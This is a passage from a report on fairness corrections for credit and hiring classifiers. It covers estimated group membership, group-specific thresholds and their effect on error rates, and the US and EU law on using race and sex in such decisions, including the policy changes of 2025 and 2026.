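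Another option is to make an assumption that gives a single estimate instead of a range. BIRDiE, a method from McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. In a test on North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. But Dasanaike found that married surnames break this assumption, because women who take the name of a husband of another race differ politically from other women in their group. Among Asian voters, BIRDiE nearly doubled the difference in party registration between men and women. A lender would have the same problem if these women's repayment rates differed from those of other women in their group. It could report the range alongside the single estimate to show how much the result depends on the assumption.

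### Fitting thresholds with unreliable records

An employer might know each new applicant's sex but have only guesses for the past applicants in its data. Awasthi and colleagues studied what happens to equalized-odds post-processing in this situation, where the errors affect the fitting but not the decisions at test time. They considered two groups and a classifier that gives yes-or-no predictions. They proved that the correction never widens either gap in error rates if two conditions hold:

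- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in recorded membership are unrelated to the classifier's prediction.
- For each outcome, the shares of the two groups with the wrong membership on record add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet. It allows an error rate of 50% in each group, at which point the records contain no information about membership and the correction usually does nothing. With errors below that limit, the correction narrows any gap there is. Among repayers, the gap that remains is at most

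original gap × (share of those recorded in group 1 who belong to group 2 + share of those recorded in group 2 who belong to group 1)

and the same formula applies to defaulters. Under these conditions, the part of the gap that disappears is at least as large as the gap that shows up in the unreliable records.

In the earlier example, the classifier approves 80% of group C's repayers, 60% of group D's, and 20% of defaulters in both. If the records are wrong for a random 20% of people, the rates for repayers appear to be 76% and 64%. To equalize these, the fitted rule keeps 82.9% of C's approvals and turns 4.3% of C's refusals into approvals, while D's decisions stay the same. When applied using people's true groups, the rule approves 67.1% of C's repayers and 60% of D's. This reduces the gap from 20 points to 7.1, slightly better than the guaranteed 8.

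With errors in the group records, accuracy is 71.8%, compared with 70% when the records are correct. The errors make the classifier look fairer than it is, so the method changes fewer decisions. Awasthi and colleagues proved that errors in the records never reduce accuracy when the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, the records are wrong at the same rate of at most 50% in each combination, and the classifier is better than chance in both groups. In their other simulations, the errors usually didn't reduce accuracy either, and any reductions were tiny as long as the classifier was of some use.

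The guarantee is weaker when one group has few repayers. For H and L, the same 20% error rate guarantees only that the gap among repayers will fall from 47.7 points to at most 32.5, because most repayers recorded as L belong to H.

#### When the correction makes things worse

The first condition is harder to meet. Awasthi and colleagues give an example in which a classifier approves 65% of one group's repayers, 60% of the other's, and no defaulters. The two groups are the same size, and half of each repays. The records are correct except that 15% of the first group's refused repayers, about 5% of all its repayers, are listed in the second group. Because the classifier refused everyone who is misrecorded, the first group's approval rate among repayers looks like 69% and the second's like 57%. The method overcorrects and cuts the first group's true rate to 54%, which turns a 5-point gap in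 that group's favor into a 6-point gap against it.

They suggest that the condition is plausible when surnames predict race and income predicts creditworthiness. It is less plausible for BISG, which also uses addresses. If BISG misclassifies affluent Black applicants as white, and a lender's model approves affluent applicants more often, BISG's errors are related to the model's predictions. A lender could check for this in a small sample of people who have reported their race, by comparing how often the estimates are wrong for approved and refused members of each group.

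Awasthi and colleagues tested the method on survey data from 1,885 people, predicting who had used various drugs in the last ten years. They guessed each person's gender from two personality traits, neuroticism and agreeableness, and were wrong 40% of the time. Correcting with these guesses still usually reduced the gaps in error rates between men and women. For amphetamines, the gap fell from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. But for cannabis, the gap among non-users grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to the small samples, since that gap also grew when they used people's true gender.

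They also deliberately added errors to group membership in the COMPAS and income data. When they changed membership only for people the original model had misclassified, which violates the first condition, even a moderate number of errors made the gaps on the income data much larger.

### Guessing an applicant's group at test time

Awasthi and colleagues left open what happens if membership is also wrong at test time. The lender then has to guess each new applicant's group, and if the guess is wrong, it applies the wrong group's threshold.

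With H and L, thresholds of 1 and −1 equalize both error rates when the lender knows membership. Now suppose it guesses wrong for 20% of people, whatever their score or outcome. Among H's repayers, 84.1% score above 1 and 99.9% above −1, so H's true positive rate is

0.8 × 84.1% + 0.2 × 99.9% = 87.3%

Among L's repayers, 84.1% score above −1 but only 15.9% above 1, so L's rate is

0.8 × 84.1% + 0.2 × 15.9% = 70.5%

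The gap is 16.8 points, compared with 47.7 without a correction. Each percentage point of wrong guesses adds 0.84 points to the gap, so a lender must guess group membership correctly about 94% of the time to keep the gap under 5 points. BISG is not that accurate for any group in the earlier table.

| Rule | True positive rates in H and L | False positive rates in H and L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
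| Threshold of 0 for everyone | 97.7% and 50.0% | 50.0% and 2.3% | 92.0% |
| Thresholds of 1 and −1, membership known | 84.1% and 84.1% | 15.9% and 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Thresholds of 1 and −1, 20% guessed wrong | 87.3% and 70.5% | 29.5% and 12.7% | 85.3% |
| Threshold of −1 for everyone | 99.9% and 84.1% | 84.1% and 15.9% | 87.0% |

If the lender cares only about true positive rates, a single threshold of −1 for everyone is better in this example than guessing group membership, because it leaves a slightly smaller gap and is more accurate. If false positive rates matter too, guessing is much better, because the single threshold leaves a gap of 68 points between the groups' false positive rates.

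#### Who is harmed by a wrong guess

A wrong guess changes the decision only for people who score between −1 and 1. In L, 68% of repayers are in that range, and they lose the loan if the lender mistakes them for members of H. Mistaking members of H for members of L gets a loan for 16% of H's repayers and 68% of its defaulters. Wrong guesses therefore mostly harm the lender and creditworthy people in L, the group that the correction was meant to help. The refused applicants may also find the decision hard to challenge if they don't know that the lender guessed their group.

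The lender could move the thresholds further apart to make up for the wrong guesses. Thresholds of 1.48 and −1.48 would equalize both error rates, but accuracy would fall to 75.8%. If the lender required only equal true positive rates, the best pair of thresholds would be about 77% accurate, which is worse than the 80.0% accuracy of the previous section's group-blind rule based on the score alone.

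Both results are poor because the lender treats every guess as a fact. Generali Lince and colleagues, who study models that predict a number, instead use a rule that works with probabilities of membership and include the guess as one more feature. This rule matches the group-blind rule if the guess adds no information beyond the other features, and the group-aware rule if the guess is always right. A lender with each applicant's name and address can do the same if it has a sample with reliable membership data from which to learn the probabilities.

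#### When errors depend on the score

So far, the wrong guesses have been unrelated to the score. Now suppose the lender still guesses wrong for 20% of each group, but only for L's highest scorers and H's lowest. This is an extreme version of mistaking affluent members of a minority for white people.

Members of L who score above about −0.82 now face a threshold of 1. L's true positive rate drops to 20.5% and H's rises to 96.0%, a gap of 75 points, which is far worse than with no correction. The overall error rate is the same as before, so a lender can't use it alone to judge whether its guesses about group membership are good enough. The lender needs to know how often those guesses are wrong at each score, particularly between the two thresholds.

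### Keeping membership away from the decision maker

An organization may be able to collect people's actual group membership while hiding it from the people or programs that make decisions, for example by using it only to audit the results. US mortgage lenders already collect and report applicants' race by law, and Chen and colleagues used those records in their tests. They note that for other loans, lenders may in some cases invite applicants to state their group voluntarily, with the understanding that the answer is only for checking compliance and won't affect the decision.

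Insurance regulators are also moving toward audits, but with estimated rather than self-reported race. Xin and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, regulators anticipated that companies might infer race statistically, both in Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and in a New York circular on insurers' use of AI. Xin and colleagues warn regulators against treating these estimates as a substitute for self-reported race.

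People who voluntarily report their group may differ from people who don't. If applicants who expect discrimination leave the question blank, the audit misses the people it is most important to count. But a lender can use even a modest sample of self-reported answers to measure the gap directly, check how BISG's errors vary with the score, and fit a group-blind rule.

A third party, such as a regulator or a trusted nonprofit, can instead hold the membership records. The lender sends it a list of past applicants with their decisions and outcomes, and the third party matches them to its records and returns totals for each group. With yes-or-no predictions, the eight counts described earlier are enough to fit the equalized-odds correction, so the lender never needs to see an individual's group. The third party should refuse to report on very small groups, or add noise to the counts, because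 the totals for a group of one reveal that person's decision and outcome.

This is harder to arrange at test time. If the third party tells the lender which threshold to use, it discloses the applicant's group. It could instead take the score and return only a decision, but that can also reveal the group. If the thresholds are 1 for H and −1 for L, an applicant who scores 0 must belong to L if approved and H if denied. About 22% of applicants score between the thresholds, so the lender could infer their groups. The rule would also still be group-aware, even if the lender never worked out anyone's group.

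## US law on group-specific thresholds

US law usually prohibits setting an applicant's threshold by race or sex. No federal statute deals specifically with post-processed classifiers, so their legality depends on discrimination law, which differs between credit, employment and government decisions.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender that uses one threshold for everyone risks a disparate-impact claim if far fewer people in one group get loans. If it closes the gap by giving each race its own threshold, it risks a disparate-treatment claim. Since April 2025, federal agencies have been giving up disparate-impact enforcement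 while continuing to pursue disparate treatment, which shifts legal risk from leaving a gap to correcting it.

The risk of using separate thresholds also depends on the characteristic:

| | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful if they favor applicants aged 62 or over |
| Employment tests | Unlawful | Unlawful, though one appeals court allowed them for physical fitness | Federal law lets employers favor older workers |
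| Government decisions | Almost always unconstitutional | Constitutional only with a strong justification | Usually constitutional |

### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The CFPB's Regulation B implements the act, and two of its provisions rule out separate thresholds by race or sex. Section 1002.5(b) generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance, and for the data that mortgage lenders must report. Section 1002.6(b)(9) applies even if the lender already has this information. Unless the law permits or requires it, a creditor "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction.

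A mortgage lender that has applicants' race on file can use it to measure a gap between groups, but not to choose an applicant's threshold. The official commentary on credit scoring, as revised in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a scoring system to use age but adds that "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable."

Age is different because a lender may use it to favor older applicants but not to count against them. If a model turns away too many creditworthy people aged 62 or over, the lender can lower their threshold, but it can't raise their threshold if they are the better-served group.

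Congress also made an exception for special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to a class of people who have trouble getting it. Until July 2026, a for-profit lender could define that class by race or sex. The lender needed a written plan, and members of the class had to be people who probably would not get such credit, or would get it on worse terms, under the lender's usual standards. A lender could arguably have used such a program to set a lower threshold for the worse-served group. The exception would not have allowed levelling down, because it gave the lender no basis for raising the other group's threshold.

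Under the CFPB rule of April 2026, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. They may still use other protected characteristics, such as religion, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise go without credit because of that characteristic. A gap in error rates would not be enough, because it is evidence about a group. The new ban does not cover programs run by nonprofits or authorized by federal or state law.

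### Employment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests, or to adjust the scores or otherwise alter the results, on the basis of any of those characteristics.

Congress was reacting to a practice called race norming. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted job seekers' aptitude test scores into percentiles within their own racial or ethnic group before referring them to employers. Referring everyone above the 80th percentile of their own group has the same effect as setting each group's cut-off so that 20% of its members pass. The program was thus a form of post-processing for demographic parity. The ban also covers equal opportunity and equalized odds, because its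 wording applies to different cut-offs whatever they equalize.

It is less clear which classifiers count as tests. A model that scores answers to an online assessment very likely does, but one that ranks résumés is a harder case. Even if a court found that an employer's model was not a test, Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

A federal appeals court allowed different cut-offs by sex in *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016). The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who managed 29 sued. The court ruled that an employer may set different cut-offs if they reflect physiological differences and demand the same level of fitness from both sexes. An employer might argue that different cut-offs on a classifier's scores likewise represent the same ability. That would be hard to show for a model whose scores already mean the same thing in each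 group. Because the court relied on physiological differences between the sexes, its reasoning does not support different cut-offs by race.

Employers can also violate Title VII by discarding a test's results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white candidates had outscored others on New Haven's promotion exams for firefighters, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and the Court found that New Haven did not have one.

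A gap in pass rates does not meet that standard by itself, because the employer might be able to defend the test as job-related. The Court allowed employers more freedom before the test, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

### Government decisions

The Constitution's equal protection guarantee covers courts, police and other public bodies. If a public body classifies people by race, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities under this standard. The Court still recognizes only a few interests as compelling, including remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law.

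A court system that wanted equal opportunity in bail decisions would struggle to meet that test. In the Broward County data, equal opportunity required a lower detention threshold for white defendants than for black defendants. A jailed white defendant who would have been released under the threshold for black defendants would have a strong claim. The court system would have to show that the thresholds remedied particular unlawful acts. A gap in error rates doesn't show that, because different base rates alone can cause one.

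The Harvard decision also criticized broad racial categories and preferences with no end date. Thresholds for "Asian" and "Hispanic" people use such categories, and an agency that recalculates its thresholds every year has no obvious stopping point. It could promise to stop once a single threshold left only a small gap in error rates between groups, but it would still need a compelling interest.

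Leaving the gap in error rates alone carries much less constitutional risk. The Supreme Court ruled in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law does not violate equal protection solely because it affects one race more than another.

Courts review the use of sex less strictly, and in the well-known case *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk tool that used it. The defendant, who was sentenced with the help of a COMPAS score, objected that the tool took his sex into account. The state argued that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would be wrong about both. The court agreed that using sex promoted accuracy and did not have a discriminatory purpose.

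*Loomis* gives only limited support to separate thresholds. The defendant argued that the tool violated due process, his right to fair procedures, and did not bring an equal protection claim. The court accepted the use of sex because it made predictions more accurate, whereas equalizing error rates usually makes decisions less accurate. The case is therefore a better precedent for including sex in a score than for changing the threshold afterwards. It offers little guidance on racial thresholds because the tool did not use race.

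### The argument that separate thresholds are disparate treatment

The case against separate thresholds has four premises:

1. A decision is disparate treatment if it would have been different had only the person's race or sex been different.
2. Separate thresholds produce decisions of this kind.
3. Good intentions and accurate statistics about groups do not excuse them.
4. No exception in the law covers the correction.

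Separate thresholds produce such decisions, because every applicant who scores between the thresholds for H and L would get the opposite decision if the lender changed only their recorded group.

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department required women to pay more than men into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled that the policy violated Title VII, because the law protects individuals and many women do not live longer than the average man. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that Title VII gives members of majority groups the same protection as members of minority groups. An applicant from H, the better-served group, therefore faces the same burden of proof as any other applicant.

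#### When using race is not disparate treatment

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues that the law does not treat every use of a racial classification as disparate treatment. For example, an algorithm might use race to decide how to interpret other information. Suppose a short credit history predicts default in one group but not in another. A model given each applicant's group can ignore short histories in the group where they are uninformative, and so predict default more accurately in both groups.

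Hellman's argument is a good one for group-aware scores. It also supports separate cut-offs when the same score implies different risks in different groups, as FICO scores did to a small extent, because separate cut-offs can then hold everyone to the same risk. It does not fit groups H and L, where a given score already means the same chance of repaying in both. There, the lender uses membership to apply different standards to equally risky people. The argument is also stronger against a general ban on discrimination than against Regulation B or section 703(l), which explicitly forbid particular uses of race.

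#### When nobody loses something they were entitled to

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that lawyers are too quick to treat every effort to remove bias from a model as a racial preference that needs special justification. If a developer notices that a model works badly for one group and fixes it before anyone uses it, no applicant has lost a decision they were entitled to, because applicants have no right to the flawed version. On her reading, the Court ruled against the city in *Ricci* because the city discarded results that firefighters had already earned, and employers remain free to change a test for future candidates.

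This reply works best for decisions about a model's data, features and training. It is much weaker for separate thresholds, because the lender uses each applicant's group when it decides. An applicant who scores just below the stricter threshold is asking for the threshold that the lender applied to someone else using the same model, not for a flawed model.

#### When an exception might apply

Jason Bent concludes in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that Title VII and the Constitution both leave some room for using race to design fair algorithms. For private employers, the main support comes from two Supreme Court decisions, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). They allowed voluntary affirmative action plans that addressed a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, were temporary, and did not unduly harm other workers.

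The Court has not overruled either decision, but the Justice Department now doubts that their reasoning is still valid. Even if it is, neither decision involved different cut-offs on a test, and Congress passed section 703(l) after both.

In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned that the law on university admissions put many fairness methods in legal jeopardy when public bodies used them, and recommended looking to cases on government contracting instead. Those cases allow a public body to use a racial remedy if it has strong evidence that it took part in specific discrimination, and the remedy can go no further than the evidence supports. An agency using a classifier would have to estimate how much of a gap between groups came from its own past discrimination and correct only that part.

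The Harvard decision, three years later, seemed to confirm the warning but kept the remedial exception. That exception is narrow, and equalized odds doesn't fit it well because the method closes the whole gap in error rates, regardless of what caused it.

Together, these replies make a reasonable case for using group membership while building a model. They do not justify racial thresholds at test time for lenders or for employers using employment tests. Courts do not appear to have applied any of these arguments to a classifier corrected for fairness.

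### Why using group membership earlier is usually safer

Many lawyers consider it safer to use group membership in training, or in choosing between models, than at test time. Regulation B bars race as a variable in a scoring system, and section 703(l) bars different cut-offs by race. A model trained with group data but used without it has no race variable and no race-specific cut-offs. It gives two applicants with the same features the same decision, so neither can show that changing only their race would have changed the result.

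The best-established way to use group data before test time is the search for less discriminatory models, which grew out of disparate-impact law. Under Title VII, a case that reaches trial has three steps:

- The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
- The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

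Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well, so a developer can look for one with a smaller gap between groups before anyone sues. The developer trains many models with different features and settings, discards those that predict noticeably worse, and picks the one with the smallest gap from the rest. The developer needs group membership to measure the gaps, but the chosen model never receives it. Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies in areas such as lending, housing and employment should have a legal duty to search for such models.

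The earlier classifier for groups C and D shows how this differs from post-processing. Suppose the developer finds an alternative model with the rates in the second row:

| | True positive rates in C and D | False positive rates in C and D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% and 60% | 20% and 20% | 75% |
| Alternative model | 76% and 68% | 20% and 24% | 75% |
| Original model corrected for equal opportunity | 60% and 60% | 15% and 20% | 71.25% |

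The alternative model reduces the gap in true positive rates from 20 points to 8 without losing accuracy, so a plaintiff could plausibly call it equally effective. That argument would be much harder to make for the corrected rule, which closes the gap but makes more mistakes. Disparate-impact law therefore gives companies a better reason to search for another model than to equalize error rates when that lowers accuracy.

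A search can't close every gap. The score for H and L, for example, is already as accurate as the lender's information allows.

#### How settled this is

The distinction between training and test time is common in legal writing, but courts have not confirmed it for machine learning. Regulation B's phrase "in any aspect of a credit transaction" is arguably broad enough to cover training. A company can also commit disparate treatment without using any racial variable if it adopts a neutral rule because of its effect on a racial group.

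An older dispute over test scores suggests that the legality of adjusting scores can depend on the purpose. Some cities grouped close scores into bands and treated everyone within a band as equal. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed banding as a way to ignore meaningless differences between scores. The court said banding would be forbidden race norming if the city had adopted it to make lower scores by black candidates seem higher.

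A more recent case involved admissions to Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. The school board had replaced an entrance exam with a policy that did not consider individual applicants' race, partly to make the school more diverse. An appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2024, over a dissent by Justice Alito. The outcome is encouraging for group-blind methods, but the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case sets no precedent.

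The CFPB rule's commentary allows lenders to use facially neutral practices, except for criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics and were designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. Using hair length to favor women would fit that description. The best group-blind rule described earlier might also fit, since its formula includes each applicant's probability of belonging to each group. Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models is easier to defend, particularly if every feature is clearly related to repayment.

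Using estimated rather than known race to choose a threshold does not protect a lender from legal claims. An applicant who gets a stricter threshold because the lender estimated their race from their surname and address has a claim much like that of an applicant whose race the lender knew.

### How federal policy changed in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. An executive order can change which cases the government brings, but it can't repeal a statute or overrule a court.

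In August 2025 the FDIC, which supervises many US banks, removed disparate impact from its examination manual. Its examiners now look for credit discrimination only through evidence of disparate treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025), a notice to bankers.

#### The credit rule

The CFPB's final rule, published on April 22, 2026, made the largest change for lenders. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", its term for disparate impact. The new version states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

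The dispute over whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims is mainly about the law's wording. The Supreme Court has recognized such claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action. Title VII, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB argues that this phrase refers only to a lender's reasons.

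Opponents of the rule have two good replies. In its 1976 report on the credit statute, a Senate committee wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named the leading Title VII case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), as a guide. The Supreme Court has also read the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans as covering disparate impact, although that section does not mention effects. The CFPB answers that a committee report can't outweigh the text, and that the Court explained its reading of the home loan section only briefly and relied on a case about a statute that, unlike the credit statute, mentions effects in a neighboring phrase.

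The wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act favors the CFPB, though its history favors the CFPB's opponents. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act creates disparate-impact liability, and since 2024 courts have had to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion as the CFPB in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (June 12, 2026), but judges don't have to follow that opinion either.

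On October 29, two civil rights and community development groups sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule. They object to the end of disparate-impact liability and to the limits on special purpose credit programs, according to a press release from their lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

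Agencies have also withdrawn their encouragement of special purpose credit programs. The CFPB revoked its guidance for lenders in June (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). On August 25, the CFPB and six other agencies withdrew a 2022 joint statement, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies jointly rescind 2022 interagency statement on special purpose credit programs* (2026). The agencies said they wanted to keep lenders from relying on the statement to discriminate.

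#### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces the credit statute against many lenders that are not banks, and has brought discrimination cases against car dealers. On August 7, it announced that it would stop bringing all disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It will still bring disparate-treatment claims under the credit statute.

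The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also criticizes the evidence behind many earlier cases. It calls BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, a "dodgy" methodology with high error rates for minorities. The figures in the previous section support the claim about error rates. But without estimates of race, an agency can't measure most racial gaps outside mortgage lending.

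#### Employment

Title VII expressly provides for disparate-impact claims. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) accepts that such claims exist but argues that they are constitutional only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It reasons that the government would otherwise be pressuring employers to make decisions by race.

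It therefore proposes a much easier defense for employers. Aptitude tests, background checks and other selection procedures would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. A worker would have to prove that an alternative was equally effective, and would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable. Almost any hiring model with some ability to predict performance would pass, and a corrected version that was even slightly less accurate would not count as equally effective.

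Under the opinion, an employer that could use an equally accurate model with a smaller gap could face a claim from one group if it kept its old model and from another if it switched in order to narrow the gap. Refusing to switch can be evidence of discrimination, but the Office of Legal Counsel also considers a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. The employer would be in a better position if the new model were also more accurate or cheaper, because it would then have a reason to switch unrelated to race.

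Critics deny that the opinion changes the law. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) points out that it contradicts decades of court decisions and Title VII itself. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, says the opinion does not end disparate-impact liability. Workers can still sue, and courts will decide how much of the opinion's reasoning to accept. That reasoning may appeal to some judges, since the Supreme Court similarly limited liability under the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

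### The motive to correct a gap, and the risk of doing so

These changes weaken the incentive under federal law to correct a gap, but they don't remove it. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court recognized in 2015. The housing department now leaves courts to decide how those claims work, as the law firm Baker Donelson explains. Some lenders that supported the CFPB's rule still asked the agency to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check for disparities, partly because other federal and state laws require them to consider the effects of their policies.

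State law is moving in the opposite direction from federal policy. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* lists California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York among the states that have written disparate-impact liability into law. New Jersey's rule, adopted in December 2025, covers employment, housing and home lending, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders.

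The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block that rule on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026) describes the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the rule lets a challenger rely on general population figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory method would have achieved its goal. It argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability is to consider race, which federal law forbids.

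A lender that would use racial thresholds does face the conflict, but the association overstates it for others. A lender can also defend its model, look for an equally accurate one with less disparate impact, or drop a feature that adds little. If the association is right about the burden of proof, New Jersey's rule gives lenders a strong reason to search for alternatives and keep records of what they tried.

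The FTC says that its policy does not override state law, but warns that complying with state law will not necessarily prevent it from bringing a case. A lender that set a different threshold for each racial group to satisfy a state regulator could therefore face a federal disparate-treatment claim.

Equalizing error rates may not protect much against a disparate-impact claim, because these cases usually compare how often each group gets the favorable decision. Under a common rule of thumb for hiring, from federal guidelines issued in 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. With a single threshold of 0, the lender approves 92% of H and 8% of L, a ratio of 0.09. After the correction for equal opportunity, it approves 76% and 24%, a ratio of 0.32. That is still well below four fifths, and the correction has added the risk of a disparate-treatment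 claim.

Lowering the threshold for everyone carries much less legal risk because applicants with the same score still get the same decision. This change closed two thirds of the gap in true positive rates between H and L.

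## European and UK law on using sensitive data

A European lender that wants a separate threshold for each ethnic group must comply with data protection law, which determines whether it may record applicants' ethnicity, and discrimination law, which determines whether it may treat them differently because of it. The answers can differ, as they do for sex, which a lender can usually record without special permission but can't use to choose a threshold.

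### Whether the lender may hold the data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from collecting or using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. According to the glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories cover a person's race or ethnicity, health, genes, sex life, sexual orientation, political, religious and philosophical views, and union membership, as well as biometric data that identify the person.

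Sex and age are not special categories of data under the GDPR. To record them, a lender needs only one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, such as a legitimate interest, and must collect no more than it needs. The other characteristics that EU discrimination law protects are all special categories: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination. But the ban also makes discrimination harder to detect. In an example from *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), a government agency uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' address to look for those who falsely claim to live away from home. None of these reveals ethnicity, but the agency needs ethnicity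 data to find out whether they act as proxies for it.

Estimating ethnicity, for example from a surname and address, probably doesn't avoid the ban. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a partner's name that reveals sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated pharmacy orders as health data even though it was probable but not certain that customers were ordering the medicines for themselves.

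The two most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and substantial public interest. Consent is valid only if the person is free to refuse, which is hard to show when the lender is deciding on their loan. Separate thresholds make it harder, because an applicant from the worse-served group who declined to state their ethnicity would presumably face the stricter threshold. The public interest exception needs an EU or national law to back it, and van Bekkum knew of no such law in Europe for correcting bias before the AI Act.

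Article 22 of the GDPR also forbids basing a significant, fully automated decision on special categories of data unless one of those two exceptions applies and the organization has safeguards in place. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it, so having a loan officer make the final decision may not avoid the rule. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit bans the use of special categories of data in creditworthiness assessments altogether. National laws implementing it were due to apply from November 20, 2026.

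### The AI Act's exception for correcting bias

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created the missing legal basis by letting providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many of those that score borrowers, select job applicants or assist police and courts. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both.

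In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the contents of Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. It also extended the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Van Bekkum gives the example of the dating app Breeze. In 2023, the Dutch human rights institute told Breeze that it could, and must, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps aren't high-risk, so the original exception would not have let Breeze use ethnicity data for this purpose, but Article 4a can allow it.

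The European Commission wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Europe's data protection regulators objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), and the final text keeps the stricter wording.

The Omnibus also postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from

- December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and law enforcement;
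- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

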